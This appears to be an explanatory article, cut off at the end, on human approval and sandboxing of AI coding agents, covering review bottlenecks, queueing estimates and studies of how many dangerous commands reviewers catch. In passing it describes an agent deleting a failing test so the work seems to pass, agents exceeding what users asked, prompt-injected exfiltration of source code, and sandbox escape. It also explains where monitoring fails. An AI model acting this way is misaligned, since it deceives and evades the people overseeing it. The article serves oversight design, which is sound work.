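# Human review and sandboxing of AI agents: why approval becomes a bottleneck, and what isolation costs and can guarantee

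## What human review and a sandbox each do

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run commands on a computer or call web services. People who use agents have two main ways to keep them from doing harm. In human review, a person looks at what the agent is about to do, or has already done, and can object. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, which makes some kinds of harm impossible whatever the agent attempts. Most setups use some of each, and both have drawbacks. If the agent has to wait for a person before every step, it can only work at that person's speed. A sandbox strict enough to make review unnecessary also cuts off many of the connections that made the agent useful.

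### From one task to hundreds of actions

An AI agent can take actions itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves its user to decide what to do about it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool is an action, which engineers usually call a "tool call". The model specifies a tool and the inputs for it, then ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses that result to generate its next action, and the loop continues until it returns a final answer instead.

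Fixing a bug takes many turns of this loop. The agent opens the bug report, searches the code for the function at fault, reads a few files and runs the program to reproduce the problem. It then edits a line, runs the tests, reads the failure and edits again. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers and found much the same order, with reading and searching first and changes and builds later. More than 45% of the actions were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command can start almost any program on the machine, and its effect can be much harder for a reviewer to judge at a glance than that of an edited line.

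Some sessions run to hundreds of actions, but most are much shorter. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The median session had 25 actions, but the longest tenth had at least 176 and the longest hundredth at least 1,438, which raised the mean to 101. A single instruction from the user led to a median of 2 actions. Because a few very long sessions can raise the mean so much, it depends heavily on whose sessions are sampled, and other datasets give different averages. The totals in *SWE-chat* work out to about 111 actions per session, while *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from recorded sessions, reports averages of 52.4 for Claude Code and 22.2 for another agent, OpenClaw.

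The closest figure for bug fixing comes from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which includes runs on SWE-Bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports. The median run took 39 to 42 turns with a smaller model and 70 to 74 with a larger one from the same family.

Now take an invented company that sets ten coding agents to fix the bugs its customers report. Each agent needs four things:

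- the company's source code, to read and to change
- software packages, the ready-made components on which the code depends, from public servers
- documentation, which is scattered over many websites
- the bug tracker, a database where customers describe faults and staff record what they did about them

If the ten agents each fix one bug in a run of median length, they take roughly 400 to 740 turns in total, and most turns include at least one action. The company therefore has hundreds of actions to deal with, even though no single agent does anything unusual.

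### Before, during and after the action

Prior approval means a person must say yes before an action runs. If an agent at the invented company proposes to delete a folder, nothing happens until an engineer clicks "approve". This is the only form of review that reliably stops an action nobody can undo. It also makes the agent wait, mostly for the person, since only 4% of actions in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged took longer than a minute. A person who approves requests all day also pays less attention to each one, a decline known as approval fatigue.

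In live supervision, the agent works without asking for approval while a person watches and can interrupt. An engineer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong module can stop it, but some of the rewriting will already be done. People seem to move towards live supervision as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9% (a turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping). Anthropic interprets the two trends as a sign that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent, not stopped overseeing it.

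That may be right, but the figures are a vendor's own, and people mostly interrupted for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that someone was watching, but not that they would have caught a harmful command. Watching also gets harder as turns lengthen. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran past 45 minutes.

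After-the-fact review means reading results or logs once the agent has acted. It is natural for code, because programmers already review one another's changes before release and can discard bad ones by restoring an earlier version. It can still be laborious if the reviewer wants to know how the agent reached its result. In one of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions with a user in the loop, the agent took over 1,000 steps and the user's side made 332 tool calls just to inspect the work. After-the-fact review also comes too late to stop an irreversible action, such as sending an email. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from business customers and other developers were irreversible, though a Claude model made that classification and the company could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

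### What a sandbox fixes in advance

A sandbox enforces limits that someone sets before the agent starts. The operating system, or a separate machine around the agent, blocks any action that would exceed those limits, so nobody has to judge each action. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a page in the Codex manual, distinguishes the setting for what the agent is technically able to do from the setting for when it must stop and ask. In the usual configuration on a developer's own computer, Codex can read files, make edits and run commands in the project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit anything outside the folder or to use the network, which is otherwise blocked.

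A sandbox has to limit both file and network access. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent with open network access could send out the keys that unlock other machines, and an agent with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access. The default settings it describes let the agent write only in its working folder but read nearly the whole computer, so keeping secrets from leaking depends mostly on the network limits.

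Egress is traffic that leaves a sandbox for an outside network. When an agent at the invented company asks a public server for a package, the request is egress, even though its purpose is to bring something in. Any outgoing request can carry information, and Anthropic warns that every form of isolation that allows egress can still leak whatever data the agent can read.

An allowlist limits egress to listed destinations or operations. The company might allow only one package server. Real lists tend to be longer. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Codex's ready-made list for common dependencies held 71 domains. Codex's settings screen could also restrict the type of request, for example to those that normally fetch a page without submitting anything.

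An air-gapped computer has no connection, wired or wireless, to outside networks, so the company's staff would have to carry bug reports in and finished code out on a memory stick. People also use the term more loosely. In a discussion among people who set security rules for the issuers of web certificates, Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, expected that nobody could overcome an air gap without physical manipulation. By that standard, an agent whose model runs on a vendor's servers cannot be air-gapped, because its prompts and the files it reads travel to the vendor with or without a sandbox. To air-gap the agent, the company would need to run the model on its own hardware.

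Prompt injection is the main reason the contents of incoming material matter as much as its source. It occurs when an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user asks Codex to fix a reported issue whose description contains hidden instructions. The same could happen at the invented company, because anyone who can file a bug there can write text that its agents will read.

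### The exchange between reviewer and boundary

Suppose an agent can't get a test to pass, so it deletes the test. The sandbox allows this because every file involved is inside the project folder, and only a person, or some other check on the work itself, will notice that the bug is still there. Now suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to send the source code to an unknown address. A tired reviewer might approve the request, especially if it resembles the forty before it. A sandbox without outbound network access doesn't stop the agent from trying to follow the instruction, but it blocks the transfer every time.

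A human reviewer judges each action as it comes up, while a sandbox limits in advance what any action can reach. Without a reviewer, safety depends more on the sandbox, so Anthropic advises that isolation matters most when Claude Code runs with fewer prompts or unattended. Review matters more when the sandbox allows more access. Meta's rule of thumb for this, the *Agents Rule of Two*, lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session until prompt injection can be detected reliably. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

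The ten bug-fixing agents have all three. Outsiders write the bug reports, the source code is private, and the agents change code and send requests to outside servers.

Making an agent more useful surely tends to make it riskier, but a good setup can recover some usefulness with almost no added risk. Willison quotes a Google paper according to which an agent's risk is directly correlated with the autonomy and power that make it useful. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, likewise links broader access to tools with more openings for attack. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase with network access installs the packages a project needs. The system then removes any stored secrets, and the agent works offline by default. The agent can therefore use those packages without network access, and nobody has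 to approve anything along the way.

### Four arrangements

If we ignore mixed approaches, the company can have a person approve every action or none, and it can connect the agents to the internet or isolate them.

| Arrangement | Speed | Usefulness | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and connected | The reviewer's | Full: any package, page or bug report | The reviewer approves one harmful request, and it can go anywhere |
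| Reviewed and isolated | The reviewer's | Only what is already inside | The reviewer approves bad code, which does no harm outside until someone releases it |
| Unreviewed and isolated | The agents' | Only what is already inside | The agents ruin whatever they can write to, and nobody notices a hole in the boundary |
| Unreviewed and connected | The agents' | Full | An agent follows a planted instruction and sends code or passwords to a stranger |

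The arrangement in the last row is the quickest to set up, and OpenAI marks it "not recommended" in its own list of settings. Using both review and isolation is probably more than routine bugs need. It makes sense where a bad change would do serious harm, since the reviewer is there to catch problems such as a deleted test, and the sandbox is there to stop leaks.

The usual remedy for slow approvals is to run the agent in a sandbox without human review. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the company's sandboxing features as a way to get both fewer prompts and more safety. Getting both depends on the sandbox blocking what its owner believes it blocks. A misconfiguration, or setup error, may leave open a connection the owner believes is closed. The agent may also find a flaw in the sandbox and use it to reach what the sandbox should block, which is called a sandbox escape.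 A reviewer might notice an odd request in either case, but without one, the company may first learn of the problem from someone outside it.

In practice, many organisations review actions that cross the sandbox boundary but not those inside it. When OpenAI runs Codex in-house, it allows traffic to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). Routine work inside the sandbox needs no approval, and prompts, approvals and network decisions are logged for later review. A second AI model now answers some of the approval requests instead of a person. Under this arrangement, the ten agents would need approval only for unusual boundary crossings, not for every action. The bad edit inside the project folder would be left for whoever reads the finished code to catch.

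## Working out how much review people can supply

If the invented company wants a person to approve what its ten agents do, it needs to know how many requests its staff can answer in an hour and how long the agents will wait for an answer. It can roughly estimate both by timing a few review sessions.

### The load on a reviewer

If λ requests arrive per hour, each review takes s hours on average, and there are n reviewers, then reviews take up a share λs/n of the reviewers' time. This share is called their utilisation.

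Suppose each agent makes 30 requests an hour and each review takes 20 seconds. The ten agents then make 300 requests an hour, which take 100 minutes to review. One reviewer has only 60 minutes, so utilisation is 1.67. When utilisation is above 1, requests arrive faster than the reviewer can answer them and the queue grows without limit. Here the reviewer answers 180 requests an hour and leaves 120, so after an eight-hour day 960 are waiting, which is more than five hours of further work.

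A queue grows like that only if the agents keep working without waiting for answers, as they do under after-the-fact review. Under prior approval, an agent makes no new requests while it waits, so the company never has more than ten outstanding, and the overload leaves agents idle instead. The reviewer's 180 answers an hour come to 18 per agent, rather than the 30 each would request if it never had to wait. An agent that works for two minutes between requests therefore waits at least 80 seconds for each answer.

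A second reviewer lowers utilisation to 0.83, but waiting times rise steeply well before utilisation reaches 1. For a single queue with one reviewer, the average time from request to decision is s/(1 − utilisation). If a review takes 20 seconds, a decision takes on average 40 seconds at a utilisation of 0.5, two minutes at 0.83 and almost seven minutes at 0.95.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that most reviews are short and a few much longer (an exponential distribution), that the reviewer never takes a break, and that utilisation stays below 1 for long enough for the queue to settle. Two reviewers who share a queue do better than the formula suggests, because a request waits only if both are busy. Under the same assumptions, the average time from request to decision is then s/(1 − utilisation²), or about 65 seconds at 0.83. Agents that stop while they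 wait also shorten the queue. Reviewers' breaks lengthen it, and so do bunched requests, such as those from ten agents that all start at nine in the morning. The formula is therefore better for showing the risk of high utilisation than for forecasting actual waits.

If the company has one reviewer and wants to keep utilisation at 0.8, it can handle 144 requests an hour, or about 14 per agent. To stay within that limit, it could run four agents instead of ten, or use a sandbox to let more than half of the actions run without approval.

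How many actions need human review also depends on the agent, and the agent's accuracy is a poor guide to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet to reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. If those shares applied to the company's 300 requests, a single reviewer's utilisation would be 0.65 with the first system and 0.49 with the second. Many organisations keep the load down by limiting how long their agents run without intervention. In a study of 86 deployed systems that the same paper cites, 68% ran at most ten steps before someone intervened.

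These calculations assume that reviewers are as careful at the end of the day as at the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited, and that a setup which asks for approval more often can have a worse outcome because it uses up that attention on harmless requests. The paper imagines a reviewer who, by the three-hundredth routine approval, is ready to approve anything. The company's ten agents would make that many requests in an hour if they never had to wait for approval. The paper's results come from modelling, not from experiments with reviewers, so the company can't use them to predict when its own staff would become less careful.

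### The limit on the speed-up

Even if no request had to wait for review, the human part of the work would limit how much time an agent can save. Suppose h is the share of the original time spent on work that people still do, and the agent does the rest k times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole task then becomes faster by a factor of 1/(h + (1 − h)/k).

If a bug used to take an engineer ten hours, two of them spent deciding what the program should do and checking the result, then h is 0.2. If an agent does the other eight hours' work ten times as fast, the total falls to 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 hours, a gain of 3.6 times. Even an infinitely fast agent would leave the two human hours, so the gain can never exceed 5.

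An agent 100 times as fast as the engineer gets the company to 4.8. If the company keeps the slower agent but cuts the human part from two hours to one, it gets to 5.6. Running many agents at once doesn't raise the ceiling, because each bug still needs two hours of somebody's time.

The formula optimistically assumes that the human part stays the same length. Checking someone else's code is different from checking one's own, and an agent may produce much more code to check. If using the agent increases checking from two hours to three, the gain drops from 3.6 to 2.6.

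### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that ran into a shortage of this kind. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

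Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but it is less certain how much of the rise was due to AI. The main estimate is that AI, at the level of use developers had reached by then, increased pull requests 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods give an average effect of only about 14% to 18%, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

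The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Any group of reviewers with a utilisation above 0.5 would have gone past 1. The company avoided an endless queue mostly by handing review to software:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
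| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

About half of all pull requests received a silent approval, without any comment, throughout the period.

Careful human review did not get faster. Before the volume rose, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took at least about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, but only because more changes were merged without this kind of review.

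A shortage of reviewers explains much of this, but probably not all. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase. Some colleagues reviewed far more, and a full-time reviewer could handle many more than three a month. The limit was more likely the time developers set aside for review alongside their own work, and the company's target counted merged pull requests, not careful reviews. Late in the period, the company also adopted a policy of approving some changes automatically, though a long queue may have prompted it.

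He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They treat this as a sign of the bottleneck, but the evidence seems weak because they compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, and a general shortage of reviewers would delay both kinds. AI-written changes may just be harder to assess, even after adjusting for size. The rise in waiting times across the company is better evidence of a shortage.

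Quality did not suddenly collapse after the loss of human review. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a steady merge rate means little once approval has become easier to get, and none of these measures would detect a defect that nobody has found yet. The results are compatible with human reviews having caught very little, and also with damage that takes longer to appear.

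### More code, but few more releases

He and colleagues had no release records, so they could count work only up to the merge. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work past that point, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who used AI without leaving a public trace.

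The main measure of coding activity was the commit, a bundle of changes that a developer records together. Tools that autocomplete lines of code raised commits by about 40%. The cumulative increase was about 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone. The number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%.

The gain shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and releasing it. Among developers who adopted agents that work alongside them, lines of code rose by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. According to the paper, this is because AI output is worth little without human effort at the next stage, for review, coordination and design. The paper's figure for the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, and any value below 1 means that more of one cannot make up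 for a lack of the other.

Under that assumption, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply output by at most (1 − θ) raised to the power σ/(σ − 1), where θ is the percentage by which output would rise for a 1% increase in what AI supplies, and σ is the elasticity. With θ = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 5, the same as in the bug-fixing example. Lowering σ to 0.25 reduces it to 1.7. The formula holds human effort at the later stages fixed, so a company that moved people from writing to reviewing could do better.

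Review by colleagues can't account for most of the drop, because most of it happens before there is a pull request to review. Some of the early loss may come from developers checking their agents' work themselves, and some may be padding, since coding agents tend to write longer code than people do. The increase then falls from 65% in pull requests to 20% in releases. Review is a plausible cause of that later drop, but so is the release schedule, because a team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as many changes into it without publishing more often.

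The release figure is also the least certain of the set. The pooled 20% combines an increase of 29% among adopters of Claude Code with figures close to zero for the other two agents, with wide margins of error. The evidence for the increase in coding activity is stronger. People often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, so the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23%, far below the 109% for agents.

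Demirer also says the obstacles go beyond review. He told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that some are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI still does badly. Some software may also have had no audience, which faster approval would not have changed. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

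Neither study measures how many hours of review a company needs. He and colleagues give the stronger evidence that human review in particular ran short. Demirer and colleagues show that code can be held up at other human stages too, so a company that fixes its review shortage shouldn't expect its releases to rise in proportion to the code it produces.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code rely more on automatic approval than beginners do, and they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's explanation is that people who can't approve everything may instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action.

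The company's data do show agents working unattended for longer. In the three months to January 2026, the threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, even when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits had changed as well as the models. The threshold has fallen somewhat since mid-January. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

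The pattern among customers may have other explanations. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the shift toward automatic approval may just be people discovering the setting, and that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more corrections. The figures on automatic approval also cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the rise in interruptions, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

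In data from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people give up review partly because there is too much to review, and not only because they have found a better method.

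Anthropic's interpretation plausibly describes what many experienced users are trying to do, but it doesn't show that they have enough attention to do it. Watching an agent takes as long as the agent works, whether or not anything goes wrong, and someone who divides an hour equally among ten agents has six minutes for each.

The agent can save some of that time by asking for help when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions direct a reviewer's attention to a few moments, but because the model chooses when to ask, they would not alert the reviewer to a mistake it was confident about.

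### When agents outnumber reviewers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, considers oversight saturation, a failure in which agents produce more than people can review and every additional agent widens the gap. It also stresses that some failures arise from the interaction between agents, not from any one of them.

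When agents interact, the review load grows faster than the number of agents. If the company goes from ten agents to twenty, requests double, and a second team of reviewers could handle them. But if the agents can all message one another, the number of pairs rises from 45 to 190. A reviewer who approves each agent's actions separately may find nothing wrong with any of them and miss what two agents are doing together.

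*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues more generally that hiring can't keep up, because hiring increases review capacity linearly at best, while the load can grow exponentially. The argument applies only when errors can cause severe harm, no mechanical check can establish that the work is correct, a person or organisation must answer for mistakes, and anyone may submit work. A hospital whose own doctors use AI for diagnosis doesn't meet the last condition, because it controls how many cases they take on. The bug-fixing company also controls its load, since it decides how many agents to run, and its automated tests catch at least some mistakes. An open-source project that accepts changes from strangers has much less control over its load.

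Saturation can be hard to notice, since reviewers can always clear the queue by reading less. If the company's single reviewer spends 10 seconds on each request instead of 20, utilisation drops from 1.67 to 0.83 and the agents hardly wait at all, so the setup has improved by the usual measures. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled while the number of reviews with comments stayed flat, and this change was not visible in the count of merged pull requests.

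A company that tracks only the length of its queue will therefore miss the problem. It should also record how long each review takes and how often reviewers object or comment. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review.

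## Measuring what reviewers catch

If the invented company records how often its reviewers object, it will probably find that they approve almost everything. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. It may well be right, but the approval rate would be almost the same if every user read every request carefully.

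### What goes into an approval rate

Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer stops, and f the share of safe requests that the reviewer rejects anyway, for example because a command is clumsy. The approval rate is then

(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and a reviewer rejects 3% of the safe ones. The reviewer's approval rate is 96.9% if they stop every dangerous request and 97.0% if they stop none. The company cares most about the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer stops, but when dangerous requests are rare, that share hardly affects the approval rate.

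Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier rate of 93% for Claude Code. A rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users pay less attention, or that the agent now makes fewer requests that should be refused.

Anthropic supports its interpretation with other usage data. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't accept whatever appears on the screen. But users have more reason to disagree with a plan than with a request to list a folder, and there is often more than one reasonable plan. The comparison can't show how many permission requests users should have rejected.

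The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. Some of this may be sensible, since someone with a good sandbox may lose little by turning the prompts off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

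### A dangerous command among routine ones

A tester can measure d directly by putting a request known to be dangerous among routine ones and counting how many reviewers stop it. The tester needs to know in advance that the request is dangerous because, in ordinary usage data, a dangerous request that nobody noticed looks just like a safe one.

Anthropic measured what reviewers catch in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm.

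The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, which examines each action in a setting called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
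| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using the checker and human reviewers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the checker alone. The other 110 commands would still have got through.

Testers also stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless reviewers to begin with.

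Fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may not have read or understood the commands, or may have thought that nothing in a test environment mattered. Giving reviewers more breaks might prevent the drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, but 17% would still be very poor.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. People are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, but these testers had no code of their own to lose. An engineer guarding her employer's customer database has more reason to read closely, and 31% of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The dangerous commands were also obvious, and subtler ones would presumably get past even more people.

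Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default for several of its paid plans, and it benefits commercially when agents can run longer without stopping. The announcement has no figure for how many safe commands the checker blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

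Still, the gap is too wide to be due to chance, since the sampling error on the testers' 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It seems safe to conclude that people who approve a stream of routine requests can miss many obvious dangers. In the company's own work, its engineers may catch more or less than 13.6% of the dangers, and the checker may catch more or less than 89%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. Serious here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose the mode themselves, and if they tend to keep manual approval for riskier jobs,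 that would explain some of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Experiments with other kinds of mistake

Human reviewers did much better in an experiment not run by an AI vendor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

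The people who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of this overreach than the group with standing rules did, and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than that group. Human approval therefore beat automated review by about 5.6 points. That lead could be due to chance, but Anthropic's testers had trailed the checker by 75 points. Yan's counts imply that the people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach.

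Several differences could account for this. More than a third of Yan's actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to expect trouble, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine prompts. Eighteen requests are also too few to tire many people. Yan's participants had practised on examples first, and they were judging everyday actions instead of shell commands. The bug-fixing company's reviewers would face conditions much closer to those of Anthropic's testers. Even in Yan's easier setting, people approved a lot of overreach. In the group with standing rules, they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

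Reviewers are also more likely to catch a mistake if it produces a visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, which could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

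A reviewer at the company may therefore catch every bug fix that crashes the program and still approve one that runs but charges customers the wrong amount. The company would have to test whether reviewers catch both kinds of error. It can't judge this from how active they are, because a participant could keep prompting the agent, run its code and feel vigilant without looking at the part that was wrong.

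### What reviewers believe about their own care

Reviewers report being more careful than tests with planted commands suggest. Among the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (people could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

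About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. If they do this reliably, their overall carelessness matters less, because it mainly affects harmless requests. Anthropic's result gives some reason to doubt that they do, since most testers approved planted commands that were clearly dangerous.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that those who review code carefully are also more careful about approving an agent's actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Developers may see code review as a central part of their job and permission prompts as an interruption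 to it.

Developers who were aware of the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Hearing about incidents presumably doesn't make anyone careless. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to examine fewer of the remaining requests, rather than more.

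Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of an agent's changes, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without careful review. This may be because a diff gives them something concrete to check, or because careful people are more inclined to read diffs. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

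Both surveys relied on self-reports from volunteers. The surveys can show that unexamined approval is common, but not how often reviewers approve something dangerous as a result.

### Older findings about watching machines

These problems arose in factories and aircraft decades before they arose with AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered the operators who supervise automated industrial plants. She cited Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, which showed that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely faults and that an automatic alarm has to do it, which means someone must notice when the alarm stops working.

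Unlike someone who only monitors a system, a reviewer who approves requests has something to do every few seconds, but that doesn't guarantee attention. Clicking "approve" takes even less thought than logging instrument readings, which Bainbridge describes as a classic way to make operators look at their instruments. Bainbridge adds that people could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

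Bainbridge also pointed out that an operator needs a lot of background to judge a single reading. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The company's reviewer gets one command from one of ten agents, perhaps without remembering what that agent was doing five minutes ago. The command may look reasonable by itself but be wrong at that point in the task.

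More recent research attributes the lapses partly to competition for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little, and the related failure of automation bias, in which they follow its suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, as it normally does for a developer who answers prompts in the middle of other work.

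The company could give all the approvals to reviewers who do nothing else. They would have no competing work, but they would spend long stretches on nearly uniform requests, very few of them dangerous. They would probably need short shifts, so the company would need more reviewers.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

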